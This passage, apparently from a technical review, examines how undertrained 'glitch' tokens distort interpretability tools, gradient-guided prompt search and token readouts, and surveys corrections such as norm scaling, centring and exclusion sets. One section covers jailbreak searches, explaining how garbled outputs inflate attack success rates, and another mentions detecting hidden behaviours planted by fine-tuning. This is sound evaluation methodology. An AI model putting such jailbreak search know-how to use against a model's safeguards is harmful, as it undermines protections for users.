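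If no feature responds, nearly all of the feed-forward output at that position is counted as error. The graph then shows influence from the right position but doesn't connect it to the token. If a feature for something else happens to respond, the graph can be wrong as well as incomplete, because it gives the token a meaning it doesn't have.

The common direction might prevent both problems. If 500 undertrained tokens each appear once per billion tokens and have similar embeddings, they provide 1,500 examples in 3 billion tokens, which might be enough to learn one shared feature for unfamiliar tokens. The graph would then trace the malfunction to an undertrained token but would not show any difference between that token and the others. It is still conjecture whether undertrained tokens mostly produce errors, accidental features or a shared feature.

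The closest published example is a malware request disguised with scrambled spelling and capitals. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace where the refusal came from. Their explanation is that the prompt was unlike the transcoder's training text. The scrambled words were probably made of familiar fragments in an unfamiliar order, so the example shows that unusual text can fill a graph with error nodes, but not that undertrained embeddings do.

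An undertrained token can also change where the model directs its attention, and the original graphs can't explain this because they hold attention fixed. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added explanations of attention patterns. They write the states at the two positions as sums of features plus a constant and an error, then multiply out the attention score:

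$$\text{score}=\Big(\sum_i a_if_i+b+\varepsilon\Big)^{\!\top}W_{QK}\Big(\sum_j a'_jf_j+b+\varepsilon'\Big)$$

Each product pairs a term from the attending position with a term from the position it attends to. If no feature covers the undertrained token, its effect on attention ends up in the products that contain $\varepsilon'$. Kamath and colleagues chose sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer because two alternatives accumulated so much error that error nodes dominated the graphs. With these autoencoders, effects through the feed-forward blocks are no longer linear, so an explanation may hold only for the prompt it came from.

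Undertrained tokens will rarely appear as output nodes because, by default, the graph includes only the most likely next tokens, stopping at 95% of the total probability or at ten tokens. Undertrained tokens therefore affect the output end of the graph mostly through the average output embedding.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have measured how undertrained tokens affect attribution graphs. Ameisen and colleagues evaluated their graphs on 260 short passages and kept only those whose next token the model predicted correctly. In a separate test on 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Neither test singled out prompts that contain undertrained tokens, so the results don't show how those tokens affect the graphs.

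Researchers can now run the experiment on open models. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, a library that builds attribution graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters. According to Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring model features, several groups have re-implemented the method for models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

Researchers could start with a test that takes little compute and doesn't require attribution graphs. They would place every token in a model's vocabulary after the same short introduction, run the model, and measure how badly the transcoder reconstructs the first feed-forward output at that token. The introduction keeps the token out of the first position, where almost any token produces very large activations. If tokens that fail the repetition test have much larger errors than other tokens, the transcoder probably doesn't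 cover those tokens.

The full experiment would insert three groups of tokens into the same places in ordinary sentences: known undertrained tokens, rare tokens that the model can repeat, and common words that don't fit the sentence. For each graph, researchers would record how much influence comes from the inserted token's embedding node and how much from the error nodes at its position. They would also replace each inserted token with a suitable word to measure how much the inserted token had actually changed the output. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) uses the influence of error nodes to help detect mistakes in a model's reasoning.

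The misplaced common words are the most important control. If they produce as much error as the undertrained tokens, the transcoder handles odd sentences poorly in general. If the undertrained tokens produce clearly more, the researchers could retrain the transcoder on text that includes them and see whether the error falls. A low error would be inconclusive, because a single shared feature or an accidental one could also produce it. To distinguish these cases, the researchers would need to check whether the same features respond to many unrelated undertrained tokens and whether they also respond to ordinary words.

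## How undertrained tokens disturb automated prompt search

Automated prompt search looks for a prompt that produces a chosen output, unlike attribution, which explains the output of a given prompt. Researchers discovered glitch tokens in 2023 while working on this kind of search.

### The same odd tokens in every cluster

Rumbelow and Watkins (2023), in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)*, used gradients to adjust input vectors until a GPT model gave a target token a high probability. Most points in embedding space don't correspond to any token, so they had to keep the vectors close to real token embeddings. The method relies on related tokens lying near one another. They explored this with k-means clustering, which assigns each embedding to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its embeddings, and repeats.

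Many of the clusters made sense. But when Rumbelow and Watkins looked up the token nearest to each centre, they kept finding the same handful of control characters and strings such as " TheNitromeFan" and " SolidGoldMagikarp". These tokens rarely belonged to the clusters whose centres they were nearest to. Many of them were among the tokens closest to the centroid, the average of all 50,257 token embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins had first guessed, wrongly, that they had the shortest embeddings.

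A short calculation shows how one token can be nearest to many centres. Let $R$ be the typical distance of a row from the centroid and $\rho$ the distance of a cluster's centre from the centroid. Averaged over the cluster, the squared distance to the centroid equals $\rho^2$ plus the squared distance to the cluster's own centre. A typical member is therefore about $\sqrt{R^2-\rho^2}$ from its centre. A row at distance $g$ from the centroid, in an unrelated direction, is about $\sqrt{\rho^2+g^2}$ from the same centre, which is closer whenever

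$$\rho^2<\frac{R^2-g^2}{2}$$

In GPT-J, $R$ is about 1.00 and $g$ about 0.06 for the odd tokens, so they are closer to any centre within about 0.7 of the centroid than a typical member of that centre's cluster is. The nearest member of a tight cluster could still be closer. K-means assigns the odd tokens to whichever centres lie near the centroid, which would explain why they gathered in a few clusters of their own.

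Rumbelow and Watkins published the distances in *SolidGoldMagikarp II* (2023). They also gave each model three examples of a string being repeated, followed by a string for it to repeat.

| Model | Embeddings | Distance of the most extreme glitch token from the centroid | Average distance | Glitch tokens repeated | Ordinary words repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Tied | 1.53 (nearest of all tokens) | 3.39 | 18 of 85 | 82 of 100 |
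| GPT-J | Untied | 0.06 (nearest of all tokens) | 1.00 | 17 of 85 | 100 of 100 |
| GPT-2 XL | Tied | 3.34 (farthest of all tokens) | 1.84 | 43 of 85 | 98 of 100 |

In GPT-2 XL the pattern is reversed, and glitch tokens tend to be the farthest from the centroid. The tokens nearest to it are very common words such as " It" and " That". GPT-2 XL also repeated more of the glitch tokens, so Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that closeness to the centroid makes a token harder to repeat.

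One possible mechanism applies to output embeddings. If a token's row is a weighted average of other rows, with positive weights that add up to 1, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it can never be the highest, whatever the final state. But a row can be close to the centroid without being such an average, and the argument doesn't apply to GPT-J's input embeddings, because GPT-J scores its predictions with a separate matrix. Three models that differ in size, embedding tying and training text are too few to establish the link.

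### The dispute over the centroid

One reply to these findings was that GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, so the position of an absent token's row reflects how the model avoids predicting the token and reveals little about how the model processes it as input. This is a good reason not to treat the GPT-2 clusters as a map of input meanings. But it can't explain why the tokens are near the centroid in GPT-2 small and far from it in GPT-2 XL, since both models tie their embeddings. Rumbelow and Watkins suggested that different starting values might be responsible, but did not test this.

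GPT-J needs a separate explanation because its input and output embeddings are untied. Its 28 tokens closest to the centroid are all between 0.0618 and 0.0642 away from it. Weight decay would produce this pattern if it had shrunk their rows almost to zero, since they would all be near the origin and so about equally far from the centroid. Small random vectors left over from initialization could look similar. Measuring the norms of those rows would help distinguish the two explanations.

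*For Those Who May Find Themselves on the Red Team* (Shoemaker, 2025) retells the episode for literary scholars. In the explanation Shoemaker describes as prevailing, glitch tokens stayed at the centre because training never updated their embeddings. This explanation does not hold for GPT-2 XL, and in any model with tied input and output embeddings, the softmax does update the embeddings of tokens absent from the training data. Shoemaker finds the comments about high-dimensional space more compelling, which suggest that the tokens' apparent similarity to everything else may partly result from how Rumbelow and Watkins measured it.

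Those comments concern hubness, the tendency of a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of many others. Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni (2025) explain how it arises in *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs*. In a space with many dimensions, random points are nearly all the same distance apart. For points drawn from a standard normal distribution in 300 dimensions, most distances are around 25, and none in a sample of 10,000 is below 20. A point slightly closer to the mean than the rest can therefore become the nearest neighbour of many others without being close to any of them.

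A typical point in this example is 17.3 from the mean and about 24.5 from other points. A point 10% closer to the mean is about 23.3 from the others. This advantage of 1.2 is larger than the typical spread in distances from any one point, which is about 0.9.

Nielsen and colleagues searched the output embeddings of five models from 2022 to 2024 for hubs, which they defined as tokens among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. When they measured by Euclidean distance, the top hubs were mostly junk, including long runs of spaces in Pythia, code fragments with unusual line endings in Llama 3, and the padding token and "madeupword0000" in OPT. Most of Pythia's hubs never appeared in a sample of its training text. OLMo was a partial exception, because its top hubs were recognisable word fragments such as "glimp".

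The explanation from high-dimensional geometry fits only some of these models. In OLMo, Mistral and Llama 3, some distances were close to zero, so distances did not crowd together as usual, yet junk hubs still appeared. Nielsen and colleagues leave the cause open. A group of undertrained tokens with nearly identical embedding rows would produce such short distances, but that is conjecture.

Hubs are much more of a problem for researchers who compare embeddings by distance than for the model itself. The hubs in the model's predictions are common tokens such as "the" and the comma, and they are often correct. On one collection of texts, Pythia was right 39% of the time when it predicted a hub and 28% of the time otherwise.

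Hubness and undertraining are compatible explanations. Hubness explains why any row near the centroid keeps appearing in nearest-neighbour lists, and undertraining may explain why these particular rows are near it. The tokens' strange behaviour doesn't depend on distances. Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat all 50,257 tokens and passed the few thousand suspects to ChatGPT, which left 374 that caused trouble. They judged 241 "merely confused", such as "bsite", which ChatGPT completed to "website". The other 133 produced stalling, insults or unrelated words. For example, ChatGPT repeated " SolidGoldMagikarp" as "distribute" until OpenAI apparently patched it in February 2023. GPT-3's embeddings were not public, so nobody outside OpenAI could check whether those 133 tokens were near its centroid.

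### Errors in gradient-guided search

Many prompt searches work directly with tokens. They start from some prompt and try replacing one token at a time. Running the model on every possible replacement would be slow, so they estimate the effects from a single gradient. Let $z$ be the target's logit, $e_a$ the current token's input embedding, $e_b$ a candidate's, and $g$ the gradient of $z$ at $e_a$. Then

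$$z(e_b)\approx z(e_a)+g\cdot(e_b-e_a)$$

The search ranks the candidates by this estimate, runs the model on a shortlist, and keeps a replacement that works.

The estimate assumes that the logit changes at a constant rate between the two embeddings. Its leading error grows with the square of the distance between them, while the predicted gain grows only linearly. Suppose moving a distance $x$ along the gradient changes the target's logit by $x-x^2/4$. For a token at distance 1, the estimate is 1 and the actual gain is 0.75. For a token at distance 5, the estimate is 5, but the logit falls by 1.25. The search ranks the second token far above the first. Sorting thousands of candidates by an unreliable estimate also favours the tokens whose effects the estimate overstates most.

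Whether undertrained tokens benefit depends on where their rows are. The terms $z(e_a)$ and $g\cdot e_a$ are the same for every candidate, so the ranking depends only on $g\cdot e_b$. With $m$ for the centroid,

$$g\cdot e_b=g\cdot m+\|g\|\,\|e_b-m\|\cos\theta_b$$

where $\theta_b$ is the angle between the gradient and the row's offset from the centroid. In GPT-2 XL, the farthest glitch tokens are 1.8 times as far from the centroid as an average token, so at the same angle their estimated advantage over a token at the centroid is 1.8 times as large. If offsets from the centroid are roughly at right angles, replacing an average token with one of these is also a jump about 1.5 times as long as usual, which roughly doubles the error. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding factor for the advantage is only 0.45, so the search should tend to pass over the glitch tokens nearest the centroid.

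Tokens with near-zero input embeddings, like the 251 in OLMoE-1B-7B, have $g\cdot e_b\approx 0$ for every gradient. They would usually rank near the middle and miss the shortlist, even if putting one in the prompt would completely change the output.

A search that moves vectors freely and then rounds each one to the nearest token has the opposite weakness. Its final vector may lie between many tokens, as a cluster centre does, and the nearest token embedding may belong to a glitch token close to the centroid. This should happen more often in GPT-2 small and GPT-J than in GPT-2 XL. These predictions follow from geometry and the published distances, and no published experiment appears to have tested them.

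The best available evidence that distance makes the estimate worse comes from GlitchMiner, a detector that uses the same approximation. Wu and colleagues limited its search to near neighbours of the current token because the approximation is poor farther away. It found far fewer glitch tokens without this restriction, and generally fewer as they enlarged the neighbourhood. Changing how many candidates it checked with the real model made little difference. This evidence is indirect because they counted the glitch tokens found and did not measure the errors in the estimates.

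Running the model on the shortlist limits the damage. An overestimated token can take the place of better candidates, but the search shouldn't accept it if the target's actual score falls. If an undertrained token passes this check, its effect on that prompt is real, though it may be weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary language.

### Keeping a search close to ordinary text

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used gradient-guided search to estimate how often random inputs make a small model rank a particular token first. They studied eight kinds of input, such as random English words and strings of hexadecimal digits. The target tokens came first for between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates on about 4.3 billion random inputs per case, then limited each estimation method to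 65,536 runs of the model.

Their simpler search method chooses the token $x$ at position $i$ with probability

$$q_i(x)\propto p_i(x)\,e^{s_i(x)/T}$$

where $p_i(x)$ is the token's probability in the original inputs, $s_i(x)$ its average estimated effect on the target's logit, and $T$ a setting that controls how strongly the search follows the estimates. The factor $p_i(x)$ keeps the search close to the original inputs. A token 1,000 times rarer than another needs an estimated effect about $6.9\,T$ higher to be chosen equally often, and a token with zero probability can never be chosen.

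Wu and Hilton then weight each successful input by its original probability divided by its probability under the search. An input that works only because of a very rare token therefore adds very little to the estimate. Wu and Hilton did not study undertrained tokens, but this weighting should keep such tokens from dominating the result, even if their estimated effects are large.

They also compared this method with a second one, which recalculates the gradient after each replacement and uses the model's actual logit to decide whether to accept it. The simpler method did better on smaller models and the second did better on larger ones. Wu and Hilton attribute this to larger models being harder to approximate as linear functions. The largest model they tested had only four layers, so the trend may not continue. Results also varied with the type of input. For example, the simpler method did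 much better on Spanish text, and the second did much better on hexadecimal strings.

### When a garbled reply counts as success

Undertrained tokens have also appeared in the results of jailbreak searches, which look for prompts that make a model answer requests it should refuse. These tokens can make the model output nonsense, which is neither a refusal nor an answer. A score that counts every output without a refusal as a success therefore treats the nonsense as a harmful answer.

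The size of the error depends on how often the model breaks down. In this invented example, researchers run the same search twice on 100 requests:

| Outcome | All tokens allowed | Undertrained tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 55 | 80 |
| Garbled reply | 30 | 6 |
| Coherent answer to the request | 15 | 14 |
| Success rate if every missing refusal counts | 45% | 20% |
| Actual success rate | 15% | 14% |

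Judged by missing refusals, undertrained tokens more than double the success rate. Judged by actual answers, they make almost no difference.

Searching replies for stock refusal phrases can also cause the opposite error. When Rumbelow and Watkins asked a GPT-3 model to repeat glitch tokens, its replies included "I can't do that" and "You are not authorized to access this information." A phrase-matching score would count these as refusals, although the request was harmless.

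A trustworthy report would score coherence (whether the reply is intelligible and relevant) separately from compliance (whether it provides what was requested). Publishing the counts for each combination lets readers see how much of the success rate comes from incoherent replies. Adding the same tokens to harmless questions is a useful control. If the model garbles those answers too, the tokens are disrupting it generally, and the result is weak evidence about its refusals.

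Researchers should report results with and without undertrained tokens, and list the tokens they excluded. To get the results without them, they need to repeat the search with those tokens unavailable from the start. Deleting the affected prompts afterwards would understate success, because the search might have found other prompts that worked. Another run that excludes the same number of randomly chosen ordinary tokens would show how much of any change comes from having fewer candidates.

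## Correcting the measurement by norm adjustment and exclusion sets

Researchers can correct for undertrained tokens without retraining the model, either by excluding them, as in the jailbreak comparison, or by keeping the whole vocabulary and changing how they score it. Each correction fixes one kind of distortion, but most also discard real information or favour some other group of tokens.

### Scaling every row to length 1

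Dividing each output embedding by its norm removes the advantage of long vectors:

$$z_i^{\text{unit}}=\frac{u_i}{\|u_i\|}\cdot s=\|s\|\cos\theta_i$$

In the toy model, this moves " xqz" below " tea". But suppose the vocabulary also contains " vbk", with the output embedding (0.01, 0.001). For the state (1.4, 0.2), its logit is only 0.014, compared with 1.4 for " tea". After scaling, its logit is 1.413 and " vbk" ranks first, even though its original row was about 100 times shorter than the row for " tea" and its direction may be mostly leftover noise.

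A minimum length in the denominator prevents this:

$$z_i^{\text{floor}}=\frac{u_i\cdot s}{\max(\|u_i\|,\tau)}$$

With $\tau=0.1$, the score for " vbk" is 0.14, far below the score for " tea". The floor has to be high enough to affect the scores, perhaps a tenth of the median norm. He and colleagues use a floor of $10^{-8}$ when they scale their centred rows, which is so small that it only prevents division by zero.

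Scaling also makes it possible to estimate how good a match could arise by chance. In $d$ dimensions, the cosines between one vector and $V$ random directions have a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$, and the largest is usually below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln V}{d}}$$

This ceiling is about 0.08 for 150,000 tokens in 4,096 dimensions and 0.17 for GPT-2 small, which has 50,257 tokens in 768 dimensions. A top cosine of 0.12 is well above chance in the larger model but unremarkable in GPT-2 small. Real output embeddings share directions, so a vector with no readable content can exceed the ceiling by pointing along one of them. A researcher can get a more realistic ceiling by reading random vectors that have the same mean and covariance as the model's states.

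The best measurement of unit scaling comes from *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, which labels each of the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small with the tokens whose output embeddings have the largest components in the directions that the head reads or writes. Scaling changed the average rank correlation between a token's score and the length of its embedding from 0.73 to −0.39. Tokens with long embeddings, many of them rare tokens or known glitch tokens, therefore moved down the lists. But some GPT-2 glitch tokens have short embeddings, and scaling raises their relative scores.

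Scaling discards information that the model uses. GPT-2's final normalisation gives each token a built-in bonus or penalty, and after unit scaling these values had almost no correlation with the originals. Reading out the final state with scaled rows also no longer gives the model's prediction. In the toy model, the scaled readout gives " tea", although the model's most likely next token is " xqz".

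Sometimes a researcher can compare vectors only by direction. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* ranks phrases such as "black hole" alongside single tokens, using a vector derived for each phrase. Because the length of a phrase's vector has no useful meaning, the method scales all vectors to length 1. It then multiplies every score by the median norm of the output embeddings, which restores the usual scale without changing the order. The method still uses the unscaled Jacobian-lens ranking to choose the first tokens of candidate phrases. A nonsense token with a long embedding row could therefore take up part of that search, but the row's length would not raise the token's place in the final list.

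Giving embeddings equal lengths doesn't remove information about token frequency either. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) applied LayerNorm directly to input embeddings, which reduced the variance of their norms from 0.19 to zero. One attention head's built-in bias toward particular tokens still had a rank correlation of −0.68 with how often those tokens occur.

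### Subtracting the average row

Centring subtracts the average output embedding $\bar u$ from every row. This shifts every logit by the same amount, $\bar u\cdot s$, so a ranking by dot product stays the same, but a ranking by cosine can change completely. In the original three-token model, the average row is (0.73, 0.87):

| Token | Logit | Logit after centring | Cosine | Cosine after centring |
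|---|---|---|---|---|
| " hot" | 0.2 | −1.0 | 0.14 | −0.95 |
| " tea" | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.99 | 0.16 |
| " xqz" | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

After centring, the nonsense token ranks first by cosine instead of " tea". The example is extreme because " xqz" makes up a third of the vocabulary and has the longest row, so it strongly affects the average. But the same thing happens on a smaller scale in real models. *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026), for example, centres the unembedding matrix with every token counted equally, so a token that never occurs affects the average as much as "the" does. Weighting each row by its token's frequency would avoid this, but the average would then mostly represent a few very common words.

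The equal shift also appears in training runs. When Stollenwerk and colleagues kept the average output embedding at zero throughout pretraining, the average logit stayed at zero and the spread of the logits was about the same as in ordinary runs. Models that compress large logits before the softmax, as Gemma 4 does, are an exception. Centring the rows of such a model still preserves the ranking but changes the probabilities, because the compression affects high and low logits differently.

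Centring is most useful before unit scaling. In GPT-2 small, output embeddings have an average cosine of 0.52 with their own mean, so a direction shared by most tokens makes up much of what scaling preserves. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* found that the built-in bonus stayed strongly correlated with its original value when centring came first. This is probably because, without centring, most of the bonus values are negative and differ mainly in size, and scaling largely removes differences in size. Centring gives the values different signs, which scaling preserves. With centring, the correlation between a row's original length and its score for a head also moved closer to zero, from −0.39 to −0.15.

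Subtracting the average row from a near-zero row leaves approximately $-\bar u$, so after scaling, all near-zero rows point in nearly the same direction. They no longer match states at random, but their scores rise together whenever a state points away from the average row. The floor or an exclusion set is therefore still needed when centring before scaling.

### Removing the common direction

Projection removes a chosen direction from every row. If $\hat c$ is a vector of length 1 along the common direction, then

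$$u_i'=u_i-(u_i\cdot\hat c)\,\hat c\qquad\qquad z_i'=z_i-(u_i\cdot\hat c)(s\cdot\hat c)$$

Removing the common direction can change the ranking because, unlike centring, it shifts the logits of different tokens by different amounts. In the earlier example of an intermediate state, the common direction raised both nonsense tokens, giving logits of 0.5 for " tea", 1.1 for " xqz" and 0.9 for " vbk". Removing it changes these to 1.0, 0.1 and −0.1, so " tea" ranks first.

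Projecting out the frequency direction can also damage a correct readout. Suppose the final state is (3, 2), where the first entry again lies along the frequency direction. If the output embedding of " the" is (2, 1) and that of " teal" is (−0.5, 1.2), their logits are 8 and 0.9, so the model gives " the" about 1,200 times the probability of " teal". After projection, the logits are 2 and 2.4, and " teal" ranks first because the projection removed the model's correct information that " the" is much more common.

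Removing the advantage of common words lets rare tokens, as well as relevant ones, reach the top of a ranked token list. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) does this by filtering out some of the unembedding matrix's singular directions. In one example from a Llama model, the top six tokens changed from punctuation and words such as "the" and "that" to a list that included "activations", "representations" and "viewpoints". The new list is much more informative, but it also contains "ambre", which looks like an unrelated fragment.

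Pythia-12B also lost accuracy when Macocco and colleagues removed a few dimensions that favour common tokens. If Gupta and colleagues are right that early layers predict common words, then correcting an early readout for token frequency removes some of what the model has computed.

Projection isn't clearly useful for detecting undertrained tokens. Land and Bartolo tried removing the first principal component, the direction along which the rows vary most, before ranking tokens by their distance from known unused ones. This lowered the number of confirmed tokens by 9% in Gemma 2B and changed it by at most five tokens in the other six models.

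### Comparing each token with its usual score

A per-token baseline asks whether a logit is high for that particular token. The researcher runs the same readout on a reference collection of texts, records the average $m_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each token's logit, and calculates

$$z_i^{\text{base}}=\frac{z_i-m_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Suppose " xqz" has a logit of 9.0 in a readout, but its usual logit is 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Its corrected score is 0.4. If " tea" has a logit of 6.0, a usual logit of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0, it scores 3.0 and moves to the top.

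Subtracting $m_i$ removes any constant advantage a token gets from the common direction. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ removes the effect of length, because doubling a row doubles both the numerator and the denominator. But $\sigma_i$ is very small for near-zero rows, so dividing by it can inflate them, just as unit scaling does, and $\sigma_i$ needs a floor too.

The corrected score depends on the reference texts, because the baseline removes whatever they have in common with the text under study. If the reference texts were all about hot drinks, the usual logit of " tea" might be 5.8. With the same standard deviation, its corrected score would be 0.2, below the score for " xqz".

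*RBCorr* (2026) uses a similar correction for multiple-choice answers. It measures how much each answer's average log-probability over a set of questions differs from the others', then adjusts for the difference. It combines the versions of an answer with and without a leading space, so that a preference for one of two nearly identical tokens doesn't look like a preference between answers. The method assumes that an unbiased model would give every answer the same average, which is true only if each answer is correct equally often. If "yes" were correct for 80% of the questions, a good model should favour it, and the correction would treat that preference as bias.

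Adding reference text doesn't solve the problem if it is the wrong kind of text. The closest measurement comes from He et al., who found that Jacobian lenses fitted on 100 English and 100 German texts gave different top tokens for 80% of prompts at one layer of Qwen3.5-9B. With 300 texts per language, the figure was 87%. When applied to identical states, an English lens showed mostly Latin script across layers and a Chinese lens showed mostly Chinese characters for 39 of 80 prompts. A per-token baseline should use text in the same language and format as the text under study.

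Subtracting a baseline is most attractive when the same irrelevant tokens rank highly everywhere. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, looked for hidden behaviours that fine-tuning had planted in Qwen3.5-4B. They turned the changes in the model's weights into token lists and checked how high a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked. Using the Jacobian lens instead of the logit lens improved the word's median rank across layers in 10 of 12 settings. But it rarely improved the rank when they combined all the layers, because the Jacobian lens raised the same unrelated tokens in many of them, and combining the layers reinforced this shared error. A token that ranks highly for almost any weight change would have a high baseline, so subtracting the baseline should move it down, whether or not undertraining caused the problem.

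### The template lens and its recurring words

Irrelevant words can keep appearing even after centring and whitening, as they do in the template lens of Gurnee and colleagues. Whitening, a softer form of projection, shrinks directions in proportion to how much the states vary along them instead of removing one direction completely.

To build the lens, the researchers list about 12,700 common words. For each word $w$, Claude writes short passages that end just before $w$ would naturally appear, without using it anywhere. The model under study reads these passages, and the researchers average its states at the last position to get $\mu_w$. The vector for the word is then

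$$t_w=(\Sigma+\lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w-\mu)$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the states over all the passages, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that limits how much the formula magnifies directions with little variation. If the variance is 100 along one direction and 0.01 along another, and $\lambda$ is 0.01, the formula divides the first component by about 100 and multiplies the second by 50. This reduces the influence of directions that dominate most states, but it can also magnify noise.

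Researchers can also steer with the template lens. Replacing the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from "Russian" to "German". But the lens sometimes shows the final answer too early, and at the last layer it placed the model's next word in its top ten only 67% of the time. Each word also takes a few hundred runs of the model, so the whole vocabulary takes several million.

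Gurnee and colleagues also noticed that a few words ranked near the top on many transcripts where they seemed irrelevant. Removing those words from the vocabulary worked well, but they describe it as "not a principled approach".

Undertrained output embeddings can't have caused this, because the template lens doesn't use output embeddings and its vocabulary consists of common words. So the repeated appearance of a word where it doesn't belong is, by itself, weak evidence of undertraining.

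One possible cause is a missing constant. The vector $t_w$ comes from linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for telling groups apart. With equally common groups, the full method scores a state $h$ as

$$t_w\cdot h-\tfrac12\,t_w\cdot(\mu_w+\mu)$$

Gurnee and colleagues describe the readout as a projection onto $t_w$, which corresponds to the first term alone. The omitted term differs between words but not between states, so omitting it would raise some words' scores by a fixed amount in every readout. The transcripts also differ from the short passages used to fit the lens, which could add another constant for each word. This explanation is conjecture, but easy to test. Subtracting each word's average score over ordinary transcripts would remove both constants, and if the irrelevant words disappeared, nobody would need to filter them by hand.

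### Building an exclusion set

An exclusion set removes tokens from the comparison altogether. In a readout, the program gives every token in the set $E$ a logit of minus infinity. If those tokens had a total probability of $P_E$, each remaining probability becomes

$$p_i'=\frac{p_i}{1-P_E}$$

If the excluded tokens held 30% of the probability, renormalizing multiplies the probability of every other token by 1.43. Reporting $P_E$, the total probability of the excluded tokens, lets readers see how much of the original readout is missing.

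The three stages of *Fishing for Magikarp* are a good way to build the exclusion set. After the tokenizer check, placeholders, unreachable tokens and partial characters each need a separate decision about whether to exclude them. Unused placeholders can be excluded immediately, but unreachable tokens may still have appeared in the training data, and some tokenizers use partial characters to encode entire scripts.

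A weight-based threshold gives a shortlist of suspicious tokens. It should use the same matrix as the experiment: output embeddings for a readout, input embeddings for a prompt search. Asking the model to repeat each shortlisted token then shows which ones it fails to produce.

The OLMo v1.7 results show why the last stage matters:

| Tokens excluded | Size of the set | Confirmed tokens caught, of 191 | Tokens lost that passed the test |
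|---|---|---|---|
| The most suspicious 2% | 993 | 175 | 818 |
| Only those in the 2% that also fail the test | 175 | 175 | 0 |
| Every token that fails when all are tested | 191 | 191 | 0 |

Excluding the whole shortlist would drop 818 tokens that the model can repeat and still miss 16 that it can't. Testing the full vocabulary finds those 16, but takes about 50 times as many tests.

Passing the test doesn't prove that a token is harmless in a readout, because the test measures only copying. A researcher worried about readouts could run the analysis twice, once with the 175-token set and once with the 993-token set. If the conclusion is the same, it doesn't depend on the status of the 818 tokens.

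Filtering tokens by type takes less work but leaves most undertrained tokens in place. *Jacobian Lens Playground*, a public website for inspecting models during a chat, omits chat-format markers, end-of-text markers and tokens made only of spaces from its ranked lists. This removes a lot of clutter, but a rare username or code fragment would still get through. It can also hide correct readings, since an end-of-text marker should appear in the lists when a model is near the end of its answer.

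Researchers should choose the exclusion set before they look at the results. Otherwise they can remove any token that doesn't suit their interpretation, and the remaining list will look more meaningful than it is.

### The cost to some languages

An exclusion set can remove a small share of the whole vocabulary but a large share of one language's tokens. Land and Bartolo found that most undertrained tokens in Llama 2 relate to long non-English words, such as "Mediabestanden", Dutch for "media files". Suppose a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens includes 2,000 for one language, and a shortlist of 3,000 contains 500 of them. Excluding the shortlist removes 25% of that language's tokens and only 1.7% of the others. A study of how the model represents different languages could find less of that language because a quarter of its tokens had been excluded.

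The repetition test can make this worse, because a well-trained non-English word fails if the model translates it into English. Writing the test prompts in the token's own language should reduce these errors. Reporting the share of tokens removed from each script would also make a loss like the one in the example obvious.

Filters that keep only English-looking tokens do much more harm, because they would remove the Chinese tokens that help Qwen3.6-27B interpret puns. For exploratory work, marking suspicious tokens in the list is safer than deleting them, because readers can then judge unfamiliar words for themselves.

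### Choosing a correction and reporting it

| Distortion | Correction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Long output embeddings dominate a readout | Unit scaling with a minimum length | Loses part of the model's own preference between tokens |
| Scaling promotes near-zero rows | A higher minimum length, or exclusion | Someone has to choose the cutoff |
| A shared component distorts cosines | Subtracting the average row | Rare tokens count as much as common ones in the average |
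| The common direction raises many undertrained tokens | Projection | Removes real information about frequency |
| The same irrelevant tokens appear for most inputs | A per-token baseline | Depends on the reference text |
| Undertrained tokens serve as steering controls or search candidates | An exclusion set | Loses usable tokens, especially in some languages |

Researchers should show their results before and after whichever correction they use. For a readout, they should print the original and corrected lists side by side and make the full list of excluded tokens available. For steering or prompt search, they should run the experiment with and without the correction. If a finding appears only after the correction, they should disclose that and test whether the finding holds with a different reasonable cutoff or reference text.

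## Repairing or preventing undertrained tokens

Norm adjustments and exclusion sets change how researchers score the vocabulary, but a prompt that contains an undertrained token still disrupts the model. Repairs change the model's input or how the model processes it, while preventive measures change the tokenizer or the training run so that fewer tokens end up undertrained.

### Reading the same text in different tokens

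One kind of repair is to give the model the same text split into different tokens. A tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, but its vocabulary usually allows many other splits. For example, " cat" could be a single token or " c" followed by "at". If the single token is undertrained, the two pieces may still be well trained.

Models can often process these alternative splits even though such splits almost never appear in training. *Broken Tokens?* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested three chat models on 20 benchmarks, with entire prompts randomly split into smaller tokens than usual. Qwen2.5 7B kept 93% of its normal performance, Llama 3.1 8B kept 88% and OLMo 2 7B kept 73%. With one token per character, the figures were 91%, 79% and 62%.

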